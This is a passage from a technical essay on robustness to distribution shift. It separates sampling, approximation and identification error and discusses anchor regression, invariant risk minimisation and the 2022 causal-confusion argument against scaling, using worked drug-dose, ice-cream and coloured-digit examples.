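| 0 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 (b = 0.8) |
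| 0.5 | 2.96 | 2.64 | 2.57 (b = 0.24) |
| 1 | 8.84 | 5.64 | 5.64 (b = 0) |
| 2 | 32.36 | 17.64 | 17.64 (b = 0) |
| 10 | 785.00 | 401.64 | 401.64 (b = 0) |

The best linear predictor gives the dose some weight when shifts are small, because the dose is informative about severity, but none once s exceeds about 0.63.

A more flexible predictor would hardly help. If the dose shifts by exactly 10 in both of the compatible models with t = 2 and t = −2, the inputs have the same distribution in each, so any predictor makes the same predictions in both. But the true scores differ by 40 between the models for patients with the same inputs and severity. The predictor's squared error averaged over the two models is therefore at least 20² + 1 = 401, so it is at least 401 in one of them. This holds for a network of any size, even with unlimited unlabelled data from the new hospital.

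Comparing the training hospitals doesn't reveal the problem either. The regression rule has an error of exactly 1 and a mean residual of zero in every hospital. Anchor regression therefore returns the coefficient 0.8 for every γ, and risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between environments, has nothing to penalise. A developer could add a thousand hospitals with different age profiles and still find the same error in each.

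A developer can learn t from one hospital that changes doses for reasons unrelated to severity. If that hospital raises all doses by one unit, the average score changes by t once the effect of age is subtracted. The developer can then choose the best coefficient for that t. At s = 10, the resulting worst-case error is 8.76 if t = −2 and lower for every other allowed value. It stays below 8.84 however large the shift becomes. Adding a million more patients from the existing hospitals would still leave the worst case at 401.64.

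The true value of t could be 0.8, in which case regression is the best predictor and its error stays at 1 after any shift of the dose.

### The formula for any number of inputs

Kostin and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs. In their linear model, an environment shifts the inputs by a random or constant vector A:

X = A + η

Y = β·X + ξ

The coefficients β and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ are the same in all environments. A is independent of the noise, but η and ξ may be correlated because of a hidden confounder. One training environment has no shift and serves as a reference. The model excludes interventions on the outcome or the confounder.

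To find out what the data identifies, compare the average of X times Y in a shifted environment with its average in the reference environment. The contribution of the noise cancels, and the difference is

(Σ + μμᵀ) β

where μ is the mean of the shift A and Σ its covariance matrix. This reveals β only along directions in which that environment shifted the inputs. Let S be the subspace that all the training shifts span together. The data fixes the part of β inside S, and any vector perpendicular to S can be added to β without changing the training distributions, provided that the correlation between η and ξ changes to compensate. In the drug example, S contains only the age direction, and a different t goes with a different effect of severity.

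This ambiguity is harmless in two cases. If the training shifts span all directions, β is fully identified. If the test shifts stay inside S, the best predictor for them is identified even though β is not. Anchor regression relies on the second case.

For test shifts that leave S, the worst case can be infinite, because the part of β outside S can be arbitrarily long. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume an upper limit on the length of β. After subtracting the identified part, this leaves a limit C on the length of the unidentified part. Their main theorem then gives the exact worst-case error of a linear predictor with coefficients b:

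R_comp(b) = R₀(b) + γ (β_S − b)ᵀ M (β_S − b) + s² (C + ‖b_new‖)²

The three terms add up as follows:

- R₀(b) is the error in the reference environment, without any shift.
- The middle term is the cost of shifts in seen directions. M contains their directions and relative sizes, γ is their strength, and β_S is the identified part of β.
- The last term is the cost of unseen directions. Shifts along them have a size of up to s, and b_new is the part of b that lies along them.

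A predictor can keep the middle term at zero by matching β_S in the seen directions, so the lowest achievable error levels off as shifts in those directions grow. No predictor can do the same for the last term, which is still s²C² when b_new = 0. For large enough unseen shifts, setting b_new = 0 is best, and the lowest achievable error rises in proportion to s². In the drug example, C = 2 and there are no seen shifts to cover, which gives the earlier figure of 401.64.

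The worst-case error also depends heavily on C. If the drug's effect could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, a predictor that ignores the dose would have a worst-case error of 10,001.64, compared with 11,665 for regression. The relative advantage of the best predictor shrinks as C grows, and without any limit on C both errors are infinite. Kostin and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the practitioner, so a claim that relies on their formula is only as well justified as that choice.

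They then compare anchor regression and ERM with the best achievable error. Anchor regression, with γ matched to the strength of the seen shifts, is optimal in the limit as the unseen shifts shrink to zero. For larger unseen shifts, both methods' errors grow in proportion to s², as the best achievable error does, but generally faster, because both methods still use correlations along the unseen directions. In the drug example, the coefficient of s² is 7.84 for both methods and 4 for the best predictor. If all the test shifts are in new directions, anchor regression's error grows no more slowly than that of ERM, which ignores the environments.

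Simulations with 15 inputs agree with the theory. The training data came from a reference environment and six shifted ones, which left nine directions unseen. When the test shifts stayed in the seen directions, anchor regression's error remained roughly constant as the shifts grew, while ERM's error rose steadily. When Kostin and colleagues added shifts in two unseen directions, every method's error rose, but the errors of anchor regression and ERM rose much faster than that of the predictor that minimises R_comp.

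### Predicting gene activity after an unseen intervention

Real data may not follow a linear model with additive shifts, so Kostin and colleagues also tested the methods on measurements from single cells. To produce the data, other researchers had suppressed one gene at a time with a variant of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Suppressing a gene is a close physical equivalent of setting a variable from outside. The dataset also includes 10,691 cells in which no gene was suppressed.

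The experiment covered 28 genes that were always active in the untreated cells. Each served in turn as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly related to it as inputs. Each training set combined the untreated cells with only 20 cells in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. With three input genes for each of the 28 outcomes, this gave 84 training sets.

The test data mixed new cells from the same intervention with cells in which one of the other two input genes had been suppressed. The share of cells from these unseen interventions was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by starting with the suppressed cells closest to normal activity and gradually adding more extreme ones.

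The ranking of the methods depended on the share of unseen interventions. With no unseen interventions, anchor regression and DRIG did best, as the theory predicts. Once the test data included unseen interventions, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor that minimises an estimate of R_comp then had the lowest error, and its advantage grew with the unseen share. Its error stayed relatively stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose considerably. These methods included invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, which looks for a set of inputs such that the distribution of the outcome given those inputs is the same in every environment.

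Someone relying on a benchmark whose test shifts resemble the training shifts could therefore choose anchor regression for a setting where plain least squares would be safer. The experiment is limited evidence about worst cases, because the errors are averages over 28 outcomes and three training interventions for each, all from one dataset with three inputs at a time. The new predictor's success is encouraging because nobody designed these cells to satisfy its assumptions, but it does not show that the formula for R_comp gives a valid upper limit on the predictor's error on them.

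### When the relations are not linear

The exact formulas above hold only for linear models. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to cases where a nonlinear map turns the data into a few variables that shift linearly, but they leave this and classification to future work. In the drug example, a trial that raises doses by one unit identifies t, and therefore the effect of raising them by ten. If the response to the drug could be curved, the developer would learn much less from the trial about the larger change, and would again need an assumption about the function outside the observed range.

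It also matters whether the cause of the shift has a linear effect on the predictors. Suppose a hospital's budget affects its doses, and the effect of the dose on symptoms is known to be linear. If the effect of the budget on the dose could be any continuous function, a budget outside the training range shifts the dose by an unknown amount. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, with hidden confounding, every predictor other than the causal function can then have an excess error above any given number. Extending anchor regression to nonlinear relations therefore requires strong assumptions.

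When each variable has a finite number of values, Jalaldoust and colleagues can calculate the worst case without assuming linearity. Their method requires the developer to supply a causal diagram, which shows which variables may influence which, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between the training environments and the target. Kostin and colleagues point out that their own approach doesn't need a causal diagram.

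The calculation works because finite variables allow only a finite number of rules. A yes-or-no outcome with one yes-or-no cause can follow only four: always no, always yes, the same as the cause, or the opposite. Hidden variables, however complicated, only select which rule applies in each case. A compatible model therefore reduces to a table of probabilities over these rules, and the worst case is the table with the highest target error among those that reproduce the training distributions and respect the diagram. The number of rules grows very quickly with the number of causes, so Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a version that represents the mechanisms with neural networks and searches by gradient descent. This search may miss the true maximum and so underestimate the worst-case error.

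One of their examples shows how the diagram helps. The outcome Y depends on whether the number of 1s among ten binary inputs is even or odd, but a hidden variable U flips Y 20% of the time. An eleventh input, W, is a nearly perfect copy of U in the two training environments but is unrelated to U in the target environment. In all environments, a twelfth input, Z, equals Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. They report the following errors for three classifiers.

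| Inputs used | First training environment | Second training environment | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the lowest training error is no more accurate than a coin toss in this target. If W took the opposite value from U there, the classifier would get almost every answer wrong.

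The classifier that uses only Z does better in the target than the one that uses the causes of Y, even though Z is an effect of Y. The Z-only classifier is reliable only because the diagram rules out any change in how Z arises. If that mechanism could also change, the compatible models would include targets in which Z is nearly always the opposite of Y, and the classifier's worst-case error would approach 100%, even with the same training data.

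## Separating the errors that scale removes from those it leaves

Developers usually respond to high error by collecting more data or training a larger model. Neither would have helped in the drug example, where data from a million more patients left the worst-case error unchanged. Many other errors do shrink with scale, so a developer needs to know what the error consists of before paying for more data or a larger model.

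### Sampling, approximation and identification

Let R be the error on some shifted test distribution. Compare the trained model f̂ with two idealised ones: f_size, the best model of the same size and design for the training distribution, and f_train, the best predictor of any size for it. Let R* be the lowest error that a developer who knew the true causal model could guarantee. Then

R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(f_size)] + [R(f_size) − R(f_train)] + [R(f_train) − R*] + R*

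The brackets have the following causes:

- *Sampling error*, the first bracket, comes from having too few examples.
- *Approximation error*, the second, comes from a model too small to represent the best predictor.
- *Identification error*, the third, is what remains with unlimited examples from the same environments and a model of unlimited size.

The blog post *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to its exposure time. Scaling laws describe how the two trade off. A wider aperture or a longer exposure resolves finer detail, but only in the part of the sky where the telescope points.

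In the drug example, suppose that the drug's true effect is t = −2, that a new hospital may shift doses by up to 10, and that the developer fits the regression to 100 patients. The error is then about 786:

| Part | Amount | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 1.0 | More patients from the same hospitals |
| Approximation error | 0 | Nothing, since a linear model is large enough |
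| Identification error | 776.2 | A hospital that changes doses independently of severity |
| R* | 8.8 | Nothing, for a linear predictor |

With a million patients, the sampling error falls to about 0.0001 and the total error to 785. Ignoring the dose would limit the total to 401.64 and so avoid part of the identification error.

Without a shift, approximation error can't be negative, because a larger model can do anything a smaller one can. But a shift can make it negative. If t = −2, a model too small to use the dose has an error of 401.64 at the new hospital, and enlarging it so that it can use the dose raises the error to 785. If t = 0.8, the same change reduces the error from 65.64 to 1. Whether size helps here depends on t, which the data doesn't determine.

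The next table shows how each part responds to the usual ways of scaling up.

| | More examples from the same environments | More parameters | More environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Falls | May rise | Falls for relations that all environments share |
| Approximation error | No change | Falls on the training distribution, may rise after a shift | May rise, as there is more to fit |
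| Identification error | No change | No change | Falls if the new environments vary something the old ones did not |

### When the test environment is already in the data

Under ERM, identification error can remain even when a developer includes every possible test environment in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* remarks that even if the data covers every intervention on the inputs, the ERM solution depends on how much of the data comes from each environment.

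The coloured digits illustrate this. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in all three. Suppose a developer adds the test environment to the training data, with a tenth of the examples coming from it and the rest split equally between the other two. Colour now agrees with the label in 77.5% of the pooled examples, still more than shape does, so the most accurate classifier on the pooled data relies on colour and is right 10% of the time in the test environment. Shape becomes the better predictor on the pooled data only when the test environment supplies more than 13.3% of the examples.

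Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a forum post, turned this remark against the idea that large models trained on large, diverse datasets become generally competent. Their example concerns shorts, ice cream and sunshine. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.9 when the sun shines and 0.1 otherwise, and the model sees the shorts but not the weather. (The post uses 0.9 and 0.25.) If 80% of the shorts days in the pooled data are sunny, the best prediction for someone in shorts is

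0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

In a cloudier place, where only 10% of shorts days are sunny, the true probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If a tenth of the shorts days in the training data come from this place, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.684, which is wrong there by 0.504. To bring that error down to 0.05, 91% of the data would have to come from the cloudy place, and the prediction would then be wrong by 0.51 everywhere else. Any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.28 in either the cloudy place or the others.

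Model size doesn't matter here because the input is one yes-or-no variable, so a network with a trillion parameters and a table with two entries give the same answer. More data would hardly help either, because with 10,000 shorts days the standard error of the estimate is already below 0.005.

No input here has a stable relation to the outcome, unlike in the digits example, where shape was available and reliable everywhere. Recording where each purchase happened is still an easy fix. With that input, a model predicts 0.18 in the cloudy place and 0.74 elsewhere.

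Recording the location does not help someone find out whether shorts affect ice-cream purchases. Suppose they have no effect and half of all days are sunny. In one town, a model given the location has correctly learned that 74% of people who choose to wear shorts buy ice cream. If a seller there hands out free shorts every day, only 50% of the people wearing them will buy. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a later post that cites the argument, makes this point about language models, which learn to predict a fixed dataset but need to predict the consequences of their own actions to act well.

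### The premises of the 2022 argument

The arithmetic of pooling is indisputable, but Kirk and Krueger need several more premises, all empirical, to derive a limit on scaling from it.

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Developers minimise average loss on a large, fixed, pooled dataset | Training practice, which varies and has changed since 2022 |
| The inputs omit variables that affect the outcome, so training loss cannot reach zero | The task |
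| The data contains spurious correlations, and large models use them to lower their loss | The data and the model |
| In use, models meet conditions absent from training, some of which their own actions bring about | How people deploy them |
| Further training cannot correct the resulting errors well enough or fast enough | How well fine-tuning overrides what a model learned earlier |

They consider the question of fine-tuning the most important and the most uncertain. They also think causal confusion is more likely to keep models from reasoning with human concepts than to keep them from becoming highly competent, a qualification that later summaries tend to omit.

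The first premise was already a simplification in 2022, as the post acknowledges, because developers also fine-tuned models on labelled examples or human preferences after the main training run. Today they also use reinforcement learning on tasks where the model acts and receives feedback. This can supply interventions that a fixed dataset lacks, but only for the actions and settings the tasks include.

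### Inferring the environment from context

The post claims that ERM can never avoid this confusion without environment labels. A comment titled *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* objects that deep networks can discover hidden variables for themselves, such as "something that is a confounder of shorts, sunscreen, and ice-cream", and gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of genes without seeing them. The reply is that a network can hypothesise such a variable but can't know its correct values without labels or interventions, and that Mendel had to intervene too.

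For prediction, the commenter is largely right. Suppose the model's inputs also include whether people buy sunscreen, which they do on 90% of sunny shorts days and 10% of other shorts days. A model trained where 80% of shorts days are sunny then predicts 0.88 with sunscreen and 0.35 without. Sunscreen is rare in the cloudy place, so the average prediction there falls from 0.74 to 0.44. This is closer to 0.18 but still far too high, because the predictions still reflect the old mix of weather.

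A record of earlier days in the same place works much better. Suppose nine-tenths of the training places have a purchase rate of 0.74 and the rest, which are cloudy, have a rate of 0.18. The model has just seen ten shorts days in an unnamed place, with two purchases. This record is about 580 times as likely in a cloudy place as in one of the others. With starting odds of one to nine, the probability that the place is cloudy is therefore 98%, and the model should predict a rate of 0.19. Ordinary ERM can learn this calculation without labels as long as nobody shuffles the days of different places together. Language models train on whole documents, so they have many chances to learn to infer a source's characteristics from the text so far.

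Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) tested this kind of inference under controlled conditions in *Counterfactual reasoning*. Each training sequence had its own hidden parameter, which set the slope of a linear relation and the noise. The model saw up to a few dozen pairs (x, y) from one sequence, then had to predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, improved as they saw more pairs. Deeper networks had lower error when the total number of attention heads was fixed at eight. Networks trained on a greater variety of hidden parameters also had lower error, even when the test parameters followed a different distribution.

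Size and breadth therefore reduce an error that looks like pure identification error when the model gets only one input at a time. But every test sequence obeyed the same causal structure as the training sequences. In the ice-cream example, a model that has learned only two kinds of place will never predict less than 0.18, however much evidence it is given. Its prediction will therefore be at least 0.16 too high in a place where the true rate is 0.02.

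Context can also mislead after an intervention. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies environments that differ in the distribution of a hidden confounder U. The equation Y = X − 2U reproduces the pattern in its main example if U is 0, 10 and 20 in three environments and X varies by about 1 around U. Within each environment, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. Across the environments, the averages of Y are 0, −10 and −20, so a regression of Y on X in the pooled data has a negative slope. In the paper's experiment, invariant risk minimisation, risk extrapolation and training against the worst group made similar mistakes. Adding summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean, to the regression restored the right direction, and a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

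They also prove that under such shifts a model must learn relations specific to each environment, because invariant relations alone are not informative enough. This may explain why ERM with all available inputs often matches or beats methods designed for robustness.

In the three-place example, the mean of X determines U exactly, and the rule Y = X − 2 × (mean of X) makes no errors. Suppose someone raises X by 5 throughout one place and leaves U alone. Y rises by 5, but the rule predicts a fall of 5, because under the rule a higher mean implies a higher U. The mean identified the environment only because nobody had intervened on X.

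### Learning about experiments from text

A commenter on the 2022 post raises a different objection. People often write about causes and effects, and scientific papers report experiments, so a language model's training data is full of descriptions of interventions that other people performed. The commenter adds that most of what educated people know about causes also comes from reading. Kirk and Krueger agree in their reply that models will learn to imitate causal reasoning to some extent. They doubt that models will learn it robustly at a reasonable scale, though they call it highly plausible.

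A report of an experiment extends the coverage of the training data. If the data include a report that a trial raised doses by one unit and the symptom score fell by two, they determine t, provided that the report is correct and the trial's patients respond like those at the new hospital. Text cannot supply the result of an experiment that nobody has done or written about.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a model can also learn from records how to run its own experiments. They trained a network to imitate an expert's recorded actions, without letting the network act itself. The expert worked in small artificial worlds, each with five variables linked by a new random causal graph. It first intervened on every variable in turn, then used the results to choose the intervention that would most raise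 a target variable.

In all the training worlds, D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly. In the test worlds, E depended mainly on D, and the network had to raise E. After five interventions of its own, it got close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's strategy than to simple rules based on correlations or on the largest change observed. In a version with ten variables, five of them relevant, the network also chose the right variables to experiment on when that combination had not appeared in training.

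Other experiments in the study used images and language. Written explanations enabled networks to generalise correctly even from training data in which the possible causes were completely confounded. A 70-billion-parameter language model, trained only to predict text, could apply strategies for causal experiments to new cases when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

This is strong evidence against the view that passive training can teach only correlations. Two features of the main experiment limit what we can conclude from it about worst-case error. The network learned passively, but its training data was full of the expert's interventions and so was not purely observational. The network also had to intervene at test time, because observing the variables was not enough. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* states that confounding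 remains a challenge for passive learners and that active training should generally produce more robust strategies. A model that has learned how to find t, but has to predict symptom scores before anyone changes a dose, is still subject to the same 401.64 as before.

### Further training in use

A model that starts out inaccurate in a new setting could also improve with data from there. In the cloudy place, the average over 100 local shorts days estimates the purchase rate with a standard error of only 0.04. But if the developer adds those days to 10,000 old ones and retrains on the pool, the prediction only moves from 0.74 to 0.7345.

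Kirk and Krueger answer that further training with the same kind of loss may simply replace the old spurious correlations with those of the new setting. The model would then do well until the next shift. They also worry that a model that acts can change its surroundings faster than anyone can collect data and retrain it. Another commenter is more optimistic, citing research on retraining only the last layer of a network. According to that research, networks often learn the reliable features along with the spurious ones, and it is enough to change how the last layer weighs them. To tell the two kinds of features apart, the developer still needs some data in which the spurious correlation fails.

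The worst case includes errors made before the update as well as after it. If a single wrong dose can do serious harm, a model that would have been right by the hundredth patient does little to protect the first.

### When the inputs determine the outcome

The ice-cream problem arises only when there is a hidden variable. If the inputs fully determine the outcome by a rule that is the same everywhere, the right answer for a given input is the same in every environment, so the proportions in which a developer pools the environments don't matter. A large enough model with enough data can then learn the rule wherever there is training data. In arithmetic, for example, 7 × 8 equals 56 regardless of the weather or which website the question came from.

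This exception covers much of the most impressive progress since 2022. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. With web search and calculation tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. Without internet access, it solved 92%. AI agents have also solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which had a million-dollar prize.

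Scaled-up models can solve problems they have never seen, and anyone who took the 2022 argument to mean otherwise was wrong. The physics results are much weaker evidence about identification error, because each question contains or points to everything needed to work out the answer, leaving no unobserved confounder whose distribution could change. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as extensions of existing results by known techniques, and the small effect of removing web search suggests that the best models have memorised much of the literature. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. The score is also an average over a chosen set, and 49 right answers out of 50 are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, even on further problems of exactly the same kind.

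*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an intervention, because in some of its problems the theoretical conditions behind a published result are changed and models must work out what follows. Five models solved 49% to 68% of the 63 problems that involved reproducing published results and, without tools, 19% to 74% of the 43 problems with changed conditions. The larger spread suggests that success at reproducing a result is an unreliable guide to success after a change, though the best score was higher on the changed problems. The new conditions are again written in the question, whereas a hospital's records don't show what its doctors failed to write down.

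The exception has two limits. A rule learned in one region can fail outside the training support, as with the curves x² and 1 + 2(x − 1). And if several rules fit the training data perfectly, zero training error does not show which one the model learned.

### When a larger model does worse

Around 2020, several researchers found that larger networks could have higher error under shift. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues enlarged image classifiers beyond the size needed to fit every training example. Average test error fell, but error on rare groups rose. They argued that a very large network can use a spurious feature for the majority of examples and memorise the exceptions.

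A training set of 1,000 bird photographs might have 950 that show water birds over water or land birds over land, and 50 that show the reverse. A large network can reach zero training error by using the background to classify the 950 and memorising the other 50. On new photographs with the same mix, it classifies the typical ones correctly and gets all the others wrong, so its average error is 5% but its error on the rare group is 100%. A smaller network that cannot memorise the 50 has to rely on the bird itself if its developer gives those photographs extra weight. If it errs on 10% of each group, its average error is 10%, twice the large network's, but its worst-group error is also 10%, compared with the large network's 100%.

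Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, turned this observation into a theorem for linear classifiers. In their model, an input with label y = 1 or −1 is

x = y μ_c + y θ μ_s + noise

The vector μ_c is a core feature with a constant relation to the label, while μ_s is a spurious feature whose relation θ varies between −1 and 1 across environments. If c and s measure how strongly a classifier responds to the core and spurious features, relative to the noise, its error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds c + θs. With c = 2 and s = 3, the error is practically zero at θ = 1, 2.3% at θ = 0 and 84% at θ = −1. With c = 2 and s = 0, the error is 2.3% in every environment.

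The theorem concerns classifiers that *interpolate*, meaning that they fit every training example, here with at least some small margin. The learner knows which of two environments each example came from. Wald and colleagues prove that there are settings, with more dimensions than training examples, where three things are true with high probability:

- Some classifier interpolates the data.
- Every interpolating classifier that a learning algorithm can produce has a worst-case error of at least 50%.
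- A different algorithm, which doesn't insist on interpolating, gets the worst-case error as low as one likes.

This happens because a classifier that fits noisy points in so many dimensions has to be built almost entirely from the training examples. To classify them all correctly by some margin, it must give substantial total weight to those from the first environment, all of which carry the spurious feature at full strength. The ideal classifier, which uses only μ_c, would also interpolate the data, but no algorithm can tell it apart from the many others that do.

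Their successful algorithm trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then uses the other half to find a combination of the two outputs that treats both environments alike. This second stage fits only two numbers, so it can't memorise anything. Wald and colleagues note that several other recent methods have a similar structure. Last-layer retraining is also similar, since it keeps the large network and adjusts only a small part of it.

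So the history does not support a general rule that larger models are less robust. The theorem shows only that bad settings exist for linear classifiers. It also describes a sampling error, because with enough examples relative to the number of dimensions, the learner could identify both features and discard the spurious one.

### Equal fits

Model size often makes no difference to which predictor training selects, because many different predictors have the same training and held-out loss. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification* and demonstrated it in experiments with random seeds. In the drug example, the training data determined the best predictor but not its error after an intervention, whereas here the data does not even determine which predictor the developer will get.

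A small change to the example shows how this works. Let t = 0.8, and suppose the records list each dose twice, once as prescribed and once as given. In the training hospitals the two are always equal. Any model that puts a weight g on the dose given and 0.8 − g on the dose prescribed has the same error of 1 in training and on held-out data. In a new hospital, the staff change the doses they give by 10 and leave the prescriptions as they were. If the dose given is what affects patients, the error becomes

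1 + (0.8 − g)² × 100

It is 1 if g = 0.8, 17 if the model splits the weight equally, and 65 if it relies on the prescription. A larger network can represent all of these solutions, and nothing in the data favors one over the others.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes experiments in which two features both fitted the training labels. The classifiers usually followed the "stronger" feature, and the experimenters could measure strength in advance. However, strength depended on the training method. The strengths for fine-tuned models correlated only weakly with those for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. A developer can therefore partly predict which feature a particular method will favour, but that feature may not be the reliable one.

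Another comment on the 2022 post argues that scale improves this choice because larger models compress their data better. Spurious correlations, on this argument, are shallow patterns that compress poorly, so they should drop out and leave the true causal structure. This is plausible when the data covers many situations in which the shallow pattern fails, since each exception then takes extra bits to encode. It fails for compatible models because they all predict the data equally well, so compression could favor one only for being simpler. In the original drug example, the simplest model has t = 0.8, because severity then has no effect of its own and one arrow disappears from the causal diagram. If the true value is −2, a preference for simplicity selects the wrong model.

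## Choosing enough training environments for a guarantee

Unlike more examples or parameters, new training environments can distinguish between models that fit the existing data, provided they vary something the old environments held constant. The number needed depends on what the developer is willing to assume about the environments. The best-known attempt to get a guarantee from a modest number is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019.

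IRM splits a model into a feature map Φ, which reduces an input to some features, and a classifier w, which predicts the outcome from those features. Training then solves

minimise the average of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments, on condition that no other classifier on Φ(x) has a lower loss than w in any of them

In the cows and camels example, colour fails the condition because the best predicted probability of "cow" for a green picture differs between the two countries, so no single w is optimal in both. Shape meets the condition because the same classifier is best everywhere.

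The condition is meant to rule out every feature whose relation to the label can change. The remaining features should then work in all environments, including unsampled ones.

### One more environment than there are dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed when this hope is justified in a simple model. The label y is 1 or −1. Some features are invariant, with mean yμ_c in every environment. Another d_e features have mean yμ_e, where μ_e depends on the environment. All features have independent Gaussian noise, and the noise variance σ_e² of the environment-dependent features may also differ between environments. A fixed function f mixes the features into the input x without losing information, and the learner gets unlimited examples from each of E environments.

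Suppose f is linear. If the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of environment-dependent dimensions, d_e, then every useful predictor that meets the IRM condition ignores the environment-dependent features, barring exceptional coincidences. With 10 such dimensions, this requires at least 11 environments. If E is at most d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, the best solution to the IRM problem relies on the environment-dependent features.

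The proof comes down to counting equations. Take a weighted sum p·z_e of the environment-dependent features, where p has length 1. Its mean is y(p·μ_e) and its variance is σ_e², so the best classifier gives it the weight 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². The sum passes the IRM test if this weight is the same in every environment, which requires

p·μ_e = c σ_e² for some constant c and every training environment e

Each environment adds one equation for p, which has d_e adjustable components, and so removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With 10 dimensions and 10 environments, one misleading direction is left, and an eleventh environment removes it.

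For example, suppose there are two environment-dependent features, the brightness of the ground and the blueness of the sky, each with noise variance 1. Their means for y = 1 are (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each feature alone fails the IRM test, but their sum passes because it has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments. There is also one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1.

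| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error where the means are (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Sum | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both (the IRM solution) | 1.0% | 93.2% |

IRM picks the last row because it has the lowest training loss among the predictors that pass. A third training environment with means (2, −1) would rule out the sum, because the sum's mean would be only 1 in that environment. IRM would then return the invariant feature alone.

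The requirement resembles the one for linear regression, where the training shifts had to span every direction to identify all the coefficients. It is hard to meet for photographs because background, lighting, season and camera can vary in thousands of ways, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real datasets to have far fewer environments than that. Developers also rarely know d_e, so they cannot tell how many more environments they need.

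### Nonlinear features

If f can be any nonlinear function, a predictor can pass the test in practice and still fail badly in other environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one by drawing a ball around the typical values of the environment-dependent features in each training environment. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and behaves like the ERM solution outside them.

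In high dimensions, almost all training examples fall inside the balls. With 1,000 environment-dependent features and a suitable radius, the formula puts at most 3 in 100 trillion examples outside them, so no realistic dataset would contain one. The penalty that IRM uses in practice is also close to zero for this predictor. But with ten training environments, the predictor's error exceeds 97% if a new environment moves the features far enough outside all the balls and strongly reverses their correlations with the label.

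This shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. A guarantee still has to rule it out, and the IRM objective does not. Training environments that covered the whole feature space would rule it out, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM could then be expected to do just as well. They derive similar results for several later objectives, including the variance penalty of risk extrapolation.

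### Enough environments, wrong objective

The practical version of IRM can fail even when there are enough training environments. The exact problem is hard to optimise, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler test of whether multiplying all the model's outputs by some constant would reduce the loss in any environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that this test accepts some predictors that are not invariant.

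The example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each of which is 1 or −1, as is the label Y. X₁ equals Y 90% of the time in every environment. X₂ equals Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The only invariant predictors are 0.8X₁ and the useless "always 0", and any two different environments of this kind are enough to determine them exactly. The table gives half the mean squared error of four predictors.

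| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, with the strictest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Practical IRM relies on X₂ even more than ERM does. In the first training environment, it predicts 0.956 when both inputs are 1, where the average of Y is 0.946, and 0.294 when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, where the average is 0.385. One prediction is slightly too high and the other is too low. These errors cancel, so rescaling both predictions does not improve the fit, and the predictor passes IRM's check. In the test environment, the true averages for the same inputs are 0 and 0.976. The predictions are far off, but the errors cancel in the same way, so the predictor would pass the check even there. Adding any number of training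 environments in which X₂ agrees with Y more than 72% of the time does not change the result.

All the predictors in this example except "always 0" give the same yes-or-no answers, with an error of 10% in every environment, so the damage is to their confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these proportions, practical IRM did about as well as ERM in the test environment. With the original proportions, it clearly beat ERM.

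Sampling noise also causes problems. In a related example with three environments, shifting the frequencies by at most half a percentage point left "always 0" as the solution under the strictest penalty. A weaker penalty tolerates such noise, but nobody had a principled way to choose its strength.

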